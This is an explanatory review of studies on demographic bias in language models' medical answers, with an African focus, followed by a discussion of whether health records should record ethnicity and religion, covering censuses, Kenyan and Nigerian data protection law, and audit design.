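Experiments on medical decisions usually give a model the same case several times and change only the patient's stated identity. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, had a model write 500 emergency cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them. Each case had one version with no identity label and 23 with a label for race, gender, income, housing or sexual orientation. Nine models gave a total of 432,000 answers to four questions about every version: how urgent the case was, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient and whether to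 assess the patient's mental health.

The largest differences were in mental health recommendations. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment for homeless patients than for the same patients without a label, and 40.6% more likely for transgender men. Models recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Differences by race were much smaller. Across the nine models combined, labelling a patient as black raised the share of urgent ratings by less than two percentage points.

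Some of these findings could be due to chance. With 23 labels, four questions and nine models, 828 comparisons are possible, and about 41 would pass the usual 5% test even if labels had no effect. But the published version of the study used 1,000 cases and 1.7 million answers, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the study's patterns remained after correction for multiple comparisons. *New Model, Old Risks?*, a follow-up by the same team (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found no improvement in GPT-5 over GPT-4o.

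A model may also change its answer when nothing in the case has changed, because it chooses its words partly at random. If it rates a case as urgent with probability *p*, two runs will disagree with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*).

If a model chooses one of two possible answers 90% of the time, two independent runs of the same prompt will give different answers 18% of the time. An experimenter who changes the patient's label and sees 18% of answers change has therefore found no effect of the label.

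Young and Matthews designed their study of pain treatment around this problem. In early November 2026 they tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of them in several versions. The patients were white, black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, and each case either stated this or gave only a name, such as Jamal Washington. They compared each answer with the one for a white man in the same case, using the same random seed for both where the model allowed it.

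In the larger of the two experiments, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. In the 50 cases written by a doctor, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The models differed far more from one another. The share of answers that gave the white male patient the high dose of an opioid ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model.

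This result is compatible with the small racial difference that Omar and colleagues found, because few experiments are large enough to detect one. Young and Matthews use the formula

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × *s* ÷ √*n*,

where *n* is the number of paired comparisons and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. If one answer in five changes between versions, *s* is about 0.45. With 50 pairs, only a difference of about 18 percentage points would be detectable, while 4,500 pairs, or 500 cases in each of nine models, would bring this down to about two.

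Results also depend on how researchers test the models. In a study that Young and Matthews cite, race did not affect how GPT-4 and Gemini rated pain in 40 real hospital cases. But *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports a 90% bias rate for GPT-4o on cases from the same hospital database. Its main test measures how the model decides between groups, whereas the pain studies present one patient at a time. Comparing groups may reveal weak associations better, but most doctors ask about one patient. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviews 11 studies of race and ethnicity. Some found biased diagnoses or fewer recommendations for scans, while others found no difference.

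### African patients and African languages

No published experiment appears to have tested a language model on medical cases that differ only in an African patient's name, ethnic group or religion. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It tested an early version of Google's Gemini on 52 short case descriptions, and labelling the patient as Asian, black or white made no significant difference to whether the model identified the disease. In most African clinics, though, nearly every patient is black, so the label would not distinguish one patient from another.

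The researchers also wrote versions that moved the patient to San Francisco, and accuracy fell. This is not necessarily bias, because a patient in San Francisco is less likely to have a tropical disease. Accuracy fell least when the case also included full symptoms and risk factors. In another part of the study, the researchers used a language model to create 2,635 versions with different ethnicities, ages, incomes and places. These features changed together, so the effect of ethnicity cannot be separated from the effects of the others.

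Researchers have tested how a patient's religion affects language models' medical answers, but outside an African setting. *Calibrated?* (2026) added sentences such as "The patient is Muslim" to 2,364 medical exam questions, with other versions describing the patient as Catholic or atheist or stating a sexual orientation. Every version lowered the accuracy of one medical model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, by 0.7 to 5.6 percentage points. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) reports lower accuracy after adding details that should not affect the answer, such as a Muslim identity or Ramadan fasting. Results like these are evidence of prejudice only if an equally irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's bicycle, lowers accuracy less.

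Researchers could adapt these tests to African groups, as they have already done for China. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* varied patients' ethnicity in tests of three Chinese models and found that Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave minority groups out of the teaching cases it invented. Researchers can also ask a model to invent patients to see which groups it links to a disease. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 cases of 18 conditions, and black patients were typically far more common in them than in American health statistics. The same method could test whether a model asked to invent a typical malaria patient in Burkina Faso makes the patient Fulani or Mossi.

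A model can also serve an ethnic group badly without any stereotype if it handles the group's language poorly. In the study by Asiedu and colleagues, Gemini identified 61.5% of the diseases in English and 46.0% in French, a difference of about eight of the 52 cases. French is an official language in much of West and Central Africa and has far more training text than any language that originated there.

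*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) has the widest coverage of African languages, testing 56 models on medical questions in languages that include Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Its multiple-choice questions test medical knowledge, but they may not show whether a model can understand a mother describing her child's fever in spoken Wolof, with everyday phrases and perhaps some French.

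*Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) tested smaller models on health-related Swahili texts that were closer to everyday writing. The models classified the texts by health literacy, trust, anxiety and skill with numbers. AfriBERTa, a model trained on African languages, had an AUC between 0.57 and 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A similar English model had scored between 0.72 and 0.85, but on different texts, so some of the gap may be because the Swahili texts were harder. If a clinic used such models to find anxious patients, it would miss more of those who write in Swahili than of those who write in English.

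### From a sentence to a medical decision

A model's preference for one sentence over another shows that it has learned an association from text, unless grammar explains the preference. The association can change a patient's treatment only if the model also recognises the patient's group, treats the association as relevant to the medical question, and gives it enough weight to alter the answer. AfriStereo and SAFARI test only for the association, while the experiments on patient identity test the final answer, but for American groups and mostly with different models.

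How much weight an association carries probably depends on what else the model knows about the patient. In an ideal calculation,

odds after reading the case = odds for the group × strength of the evidence in the case.

A stereotype can change a model's estimate more when the case contains little other evidence. For example, it might lead the model to double the odds that a mother will not return for her child's next vaccine. If the case gives strong evidence that she will not return, the estimate might rise from 99% to 99.5%, which would not change the advice. If the case contains little information about her, the estimate could rise from 50% to 67%, which might be enough to change it. This may be one reason labels had their largest effects on mental health assessments, since an emergency case about chest pain contains little information about the patient's state of mind.

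Stereotypes are therefore more likely to affect questions about trust, honesty or willingness to follow treatment than a diagnosis from a blood test. A model's written advice may also differ between groups in ways that these experiments would miss, because they score a choice or a number. For example, a model could recommend the right drug to both a Hausa and an Igbo mother but explain the side effects to only one of them.

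A suitable experiment would be cheap to run. Young and Matthews paid about $15 for the answers they collected from commercial models. Researchers in Nigeria could write a few hundred clinic cases and vary the mother's name, using several Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba names. The Yoruba names would include both Muslim and Christian ones, to separate the effect of religion from that of ethnicity. All the names would have to suggest similar levels of wealth and schooling. The researchers would need to run each case more than once without changes, to measure random variation, and have nurses rate the advice without knowing which name was used.

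## Whether health data should record ethnicity and religion: opinion, law and guidance

A health ministry can check whether its vaccination teams miss one ethnic group more than another only if someone has recorded each family's ethnicity. A militia could use the same records to choose which homes to target. Most people in this dispute accept both points but disagree about which matters more in a particular country and who should hold the records.

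### The case for recording

Victora and colleagues want governments to record ethnicity in surveys and routine administrative and health systems, so that officials can follow gaps over time, direct help and check whether it reached every group. They regard the gaps in child survival as a violation of human rights for which governments should answer. They cite target 17.18 of the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN member states adopted in 2015, in support. The target is for data to be broken down by income, gender, age, race, ethnicity, migratory status, disability, location and "other characteristics relevant in national contexts". Religion is not listed, but a government could include it under the last phrase. Nigeria would have a good argument for including it, because the gap in vaccination between its Muslim and Christian children is large.

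Azhar and colleagues also want national health systems to track outcomes by ethnic group, and warn that gaps otherwise go undetected.

Records of ethnicity also let outsiders check whether governments favour some groups. Franck and Rainer found that more babies survived under a president from their mother's ethnic group. They could show this only because DHS interviewers had asked mothers their ethnicity. Without those answers, nobody could have measured the effect of a president favouring one group, for example when choosing where to build clinics.

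Many household surveys already ask about ethnicity, so the proposal would mostly change vaccination registers, hospital files and insurance databases. These records cover far more people than a survey. In a survey of 5,000 children of vaccination age, a group that makes up 1% of the population would account for about 50. If half of those 50 are vaccinated, the estimate of the group's vaccination rate has a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

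But a register lists only the children who reached a clinic. To find out what share of a group is vaccinated, officials need

coverage = vaccinated children from the group ÷ all children from the group,

and the second number usually comes from a census. Suppose a district has 10,000 children from one group and its clinics have vaccinated 8,000 of them. True coverage is 80%. If a fifth of the parents gave the census a different name for their group, as some Garre families in Kenya may have done, the census shows only 8,000 children and coverage appears to be 100%.

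Officials in some countries could not attempt the calculation. Kenya has published no ethnic totals below national level since the 1989 census, according to Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley, and Tanzania's census last asked about ethnicity in 1967. A register could still show which groups start their vaccines but don't finish them, because that comparison needs only the children already in it. It would reveal much less about children who never start, whom outreach programmes are trying to find.

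### Which censuses ask

African governments have made different choices about their censuses, and some have changed their minds. The table summarises Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley's account.

| Country | What the census has asked |
|---|---|
| Kenya | Tribe, in every census since 1948 |
| Uganda | Tribe and religion in 1959; neither in 1969 or 1980; both again in 1991, 2002 and 2014 |
| Ghana | Tribe and religion in 1960; neither in 1970 or 1984; ethnicity and religion in 2000 and 2010 |
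| Tanzania | No ethnicity question since 1967 |
| Namibia | Language, in place of apartheid's racial categories |
| Mauritius | No question on communal identity since the 1980s, but one on ancestral language |
| Rwanda | No ethnicity question since the 1994 genocide |

The United Nations treats ethnicity, language and religion as optional census topics. It recommends letting people describe themselves and give more than one answer. Kenya allows only one, so the child of a Kikuyu and a Luo has to be counted as one or the other.

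Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley cite an analysis by Lieberman and Singh of 1,333 census questionnaires from 156 countries between 1800 and 2005. Three quarters included a question about at least one of race, language, religion, caste, indigeneity or tribe, and such questions were most common in sub-Saharan Africa. Lieberman and Singh also found that counting ethnic groups is associated with the outbreak of conflict between them. This is weak evidence that counting causes conflict, since governments may be more inclined to count groups that are already rivals. They warn against drawing policy conclusions from this finding, because counting may also help to reduce severe inequality.

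Under apartheid, South African officials classified people by race to deny them rights. The country now collects similar information to measure and reduce the inequality that apartheid left.

### Fears about the list in Kenya and Rwanda

Ethnic totals in Kenya affect large and small groups differently. The five largest groups make up about 65% of the population, and their politicians compete for control of the state. When a newspaper printed leaked figures from the 1999 census, it presented them as a ranking in which the Luo had dropped from third to fourth. The 17 small minorities that Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley list make up less than 1% of the population between them, so their numbers are no threat to other groups. Being listed in the census can support their claims to land, development money or representation. Kenya's 2010 constitution promised help to marginalised communities, but Balaton-Chrimes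 and Cooley find that these communities have yet to benefit. They conclude that there is no satisfactory general answer to whether to count ethnicity, and that it depends on how people use the figures.

The dispute in Kenya is about population totals, but a health ministry mainly needs rates, such as the share of each group's children who are vaccinated. A survey can estimate these rates without counting every member of every group, which is a reason to prefer surveys to registers where ethnic totals are highly contentious politically. However, surveys provide little information about the smallest groups, whose members have the most to gain from being counted.

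Balaton-Chrimes is more sceptical about collecting better data, and argues that Kenyan officials and citizens keep ethnic categories vague on purpose. Many researchers instead assume that a government's confusion about ethnic groups is a failure it should correct. The warning that digital identity systems will end this vagueness also applies to health records. Today a parent loses nothing by giving one answer about a child's ethnicity to the census and another to a clinic. If the clinic's ethnicity code goes into a national health record, other hospitals that treat the child may see it, and another government office could copy it.

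However, if the data are too vague to identify which families belong to a group, nobody can show that the group's children are dying at a higher rate, and the government escapes blame for it.

Rwanda is the strongest case against recording ethnicity. Colonial authorities counted Hutu and Tutsi separately and systematically favoured the Tutsi minority. Identity cards continued to state each holder's group, and during the 1994 genocide killers at roadblocks used the cards to pick out Tutsi. Since then, the government has pursued a policy that scholars call "ethnic amnesia", and the census no longer records ethnicity.

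As a result, the health effects of the old division are now very hard to study. Brockerhoff and Hewett could compare the survival of Tutsi children with that of other Rwandan children because a 1992 survey had recorded their mothers' ethnicity. Rwanda is not among the 36 countries that Victora and colleagues analysed, all of which had data on ethnicity or a substitute such as language. Rwandans cannot show whether the old gap has closed or reversed. A government might reasonably accept this loss after a genocide, but the policy also protects any government that favours one group, because critics have no figures to prove it.

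### What people in five countries think about bias in health AI

The largest study of African opinion on this subject asked about bias in AI, not about what health records should contain. Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Globalizing Fairness*, surveyed 672 members of the public in November 2023: 169 in Nigeria, 128 in South Africa, and 125 each in Kenya, Ghana and Rwanda. They also surveyed 57 experts in machine learning, health or policy, and interviewed 28 of them. (The abstract gives the number of experts as 30, and a table of their backgrounds lists 50.)

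In the public survey, researchers asked people whether each of 19 characteristics, including ethnic group, religion, language, schooling and their country's colonial history, would make an AI tool for health work better, worse or the same "for me". Experts rated how likely such characteristics were to make a tool work differently for groups of people in Africa. The researchers also asked both groups about colonialism.

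| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics most often expected to matter | Schooling, rural or urban home, national income, disability, country of residence | Schooling, national income, language, rural or urban home, race |
| Characteristics least often expected to matter | Religion, sexual orientation | Religion, sexual orientation |
| Does colonialism have a bearing on AI? | Yes 9%, maybe 36%, no 55% | Yes 57%, maybe 7%, no 36% |

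Ethnicity was not in the top five for either the public or the experts. Between 18% and 36% of the public, depending on the characteristic, expected a tool to work differently for them. For most characteristics, between 52% and 90% of experts considered a difference very or extremely likely. Colonial history was the characteristic the public most often expected to make a tool work worse for them. South Africans were the most likely to expect worse treatment and to see a link between AI and colonialism.

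Asiedu and colleagues suggest that experts worry more about colonialism because they know the academic debate about it, and because interviews draw out more thoughtful answers than surveys do. The wording of the questions may also explain part of the difference. If a tool worked badly for one person in five, every expert could correctly predict a difference between groups, while only 20% of the public could correctly say that it would work worse for them. The two results would then be consistent. On colonialism, the public answered a general question about AI, while the experts answered one about health care in former colonies. With only 28 experts, the 57% figure also has a margin of error of about 18 points.

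In the interviews, several experts traced today's ethnic and religious gaps to colonial rule. One said that some of the best hospitals in Malawi and Zambia had belonged to churches. Another said that colonial officials in Zambia had favoured five or six of its 72 tribes, and that those tribes' regions remain better educated and more open to new technology. An Ethiopian expert saw no such effect, since Ethiopia had never been a colony. Several others blamed poor leadership or thought it was time to move on from the colonial past. The accounts that blame colonial rule fit the evidence that colonial medicine left lasting distrust in central Africa, but they are opinions about history that the study did not test.

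Religion's low ranking is a poor reason to leave it out of an audit, because a model trained on Nigerian vaccination data could easily score Muslim and Christian children differently. The people surveyed may also be the least likely to be harmed by a biased tool. They had to have finished secondary school, read complex English very well and know something about AI, and almost six in ten were under 30. A Fulani herder who speaks no English might rank ethnicity and religion differently.

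Nobody asked the people in this study whether a hospital should record their ethnic group or religion, so the study cannot show which side of the dispute most Africans would take. Kenya's 2019 census offers slight evidence that few people strongly object to naming a group, since only about 0.4% chose to be listed simply as "Kenyan". However, answering a census enumerator may feel less risky than giving an answer that stays in a medical file, and some people may have named a group because they feared losing out otherwise.

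### Data protection law in Kenya and Nigeria

Kenya and Nigeria both give special legal protection to data about ethnicity, religious belief and health. The table compares how the two countries define sensitive personal data, using Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained*.

| | Kenya, Act of 2019 | Nigeria, Act of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
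| Ethnicity | Race and "ethnic social origin" | "Race or ethnic origin" |
| Religion | "Conscience" and "belief" | Religious or similar beliefs |
| Health | Health status | Health status |
| Other examples | Property details, marital status, genetic data | Sex life, political opinions, trade union membership |

A health database in either country is therefore sensitive even without an ethnicity column. Adding one does not change the database's legal category, but it increases the harm that a leak could do.

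Kenya's definition of sensitive data covers data "revealing" a person's ethnic origin. Read literally, this could include many surnames and home villages, since software can infer a Kenyan's probable ethnic group from them. On that reading, a developer who deletes the ethnicity column might still hold sensitive data, and an auditor who infers people's groups from their names would create more of it. Regulators may well read the definition more narrowly, because otherwise almost any list of Kenyan names would need special protection.

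Facts about a family's circumstances could be as sensitive in law as the ethnicity they are meant to replace. Kenya's health insurance model uses data on housing and possessions, and the country's legal definition of sensitive data includes property details.

Kenya and Nigeria both allow some uses of sensitive data. Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) has separate sections on the permitted grounds for using sensitive data, on health data and on automated decisions about individuals. *The Data Protection General Regulations 2021* (2021) add exemptions for the public interest and for a "permitted health situation". Kenya also passed a Digital Health Act in 2023, and Transform Health Kenya (2026) reprints both Kenyan Acts in a guide with compliance steps for health organisations. In Nigeria, an organisation may use sensitive data where this is necessary for "substantial public interest" and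 another law provides the basis. The Nigerian Act does not define the phrase.

An auditor who wants to compare a model's errors between ethnic groups would probably need one of these exemptions or the families' consent. A public interest argument seems reasonable, because the audit would check whether a public service treats people equally. In Nigeria the exemption needs a basis in law, so this argument would be much safer if a health or insurance law required such audits. Without such a law, a cautious ministry may refuse to release the data, and the rules protecting data on ethnicity would then prevent the audit.

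Kenya's regulations call for an impact assessment before some uses of personal data, and for an audit of whether the organisation has complied with the assessment report. An organisation could pass this audit by keeping its data secure and its paperwork complete, even if its model misses twice as many poor families in one ethnic group as in another.

### Guidance written for race

The most detailed recent guidance on whether health models should use group membership comes from the United States and deals with race. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists points to consider at each stage of a model's life, from its purpose to its use in a clinic. Its general rule is to include race only when doing so can make the model fairer and the developers clearly understand what race represents in their data.

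Before including race in a model, developers should ask whether more direct information could supplement or replace it. In one study that Were and colleagues cite, adding data such as location, income, wealth, language and education improved a model's predictions of which Black patients would die in hospital. But Were and colleagues warn that simply deleting race can do greater harm if race is related to important causes of illness that the other data do not capture. They recommend comparing the model's performance between groups during development, having an independent auditor test it before use, and continuing to check it afterwards. They also suggest a trial in "silent mode", in which the model runs on a clinic's real patients but staff do not see its scores.

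Most of this also applies to ethnicity in Africa, where asking what a category represents may be even more useful. If the developers of the Ethiopian model of antenatal care had asked what the Somali region's name represented, they might have looked for data on distance and staffing. Were and colleagues also point out that racial categories change over time and differ in meaning between countries, which is true of ethnic categories in Africa too.

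Other parts of the guidance are harder to apply in Africa. It depends on developers being able to obtain better information, but Asiedu and colleagues note that most patient records in Africa are still on paper, and household surveys often don't record the distance to a clinic. Were and colleagues recommend consulting representatives of each group. In Kenya, where politicians compete to speak for ethnic groups and the groups split and merge, choosing the representatives could itself start a dispute. The guidance does not cover religion. It mainly addresses the harm a model can do, whereas the worst fear in Rwanda is about the record itself. Were and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs testing on real projects, and nobody appears to have tried it on an African one.

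Copying another country's list of groups is a common mistake. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI. Of these, 67% compared sexes and 64% compared races or ethnic groups, but religion does not appear in their list of the characteristics used. They recommend asking patients and staff which people could be harmed before deciding which groups to compare, and mention language and the urban-rural divide as examples that matter in Africa. In interviews at a single American hospital system, they identified 11 groups at risk, mostly defined by patients' illnesses or economic circumstances. An African hospital that did the same might find that patients who speak a language none of its nurses know are most at risk.

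### Four ways to handle ethnicity and religion

A health programme that uses a predictive model can include people's ethnicity or religion as an input, use it only to audit the model, replace it with direct measures of their circumstances, or not collect it.

| Practice | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Use in prediction | Corrects the scores of high-risk people whose names or homes suggest another group | Old data misled about the Djerma of Niger; the race multiplier made kidney estimates worse in three African countries |
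| Use only in an audit | Researchers in Togo compared errors by ethnicity and religion without giving either to the model | Small groups need extra interviews; Togo's audit left out families without phones |
| Direct measures instead | In Nigeria, families' circumstances explain most of the vaccination gap between Igbo and Hausa or Fulani children | Wealth, schooling and residence left large gaps in child deaths in most of 36 countries |
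| No collection | No list exists for anyone to steal or misuse | Names and places can still reveal the group; nobody can check for unequal errors |

The practical case for using ethnicity or religion in a prediction is modest. Both ranked outside the top ten features in Ja'afar and Uthman's model of anaemia in Nigeria, so the model could probably predict anaemia about as well without them for most children. The case is stronger for an outreach programme that only offers help, but even there, staff should retrain the model whenever a new survey appears.

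Direct measures, such as a blood test or the distance to a clinic, are preferable to ethnic or religious labels when they record the actual cause, but the measures that surveys usually contain often don't. If adjusting for wealth, schooling and urban residence leaves most of a gap between groups, a model with only those three features will underestimate the risk of the worst-off group. Developers can discover this only by comparing predictions with outcomes in each group, so they need group labels for a sample of people even if the model never uses them.

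An audit requires much less data than a register does. Suppose a cash programme misses 50% of poor families in one ethnic group and 60% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the auditor needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

poor families in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. With 0.5 and 0.6, *n* is 384. If 30% of households are poor, the auditor has to interview about 1,280 households from each group, or 2,560 in all. In a programme with a million households, fewer than one in 390 would have to reveal their ethnicity, and the auditor could delete the answers afterwards.

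For a group that makes up 2% of the population, however, a random sample would need 64,000 households to include 1,280 of theirs. Auditors would instead have to look for families in places where the group is known to live, and would miss members who have moved away. Auditors also can't force anyone to act on their findings. If they find that the model misses one group more often, the programme still has to collect better information, add the group to the model or send staff to look for the families the model missed.

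Leaving ethnicity out of health data makes most sense where a list of people's ethnicity could get them killed and other data do not reveal it. Rwanda may be such a place. Hutu and Tutsi share a language and live side by side, so names and villages are probably weak clues to ethnicity. Surnames and home counties are much better clues in Kenya. If a Kenyan insurer stopped recording ethnicity, its files would still contain most of that information, but its auditors could no longer compare ethnic groups reliably.
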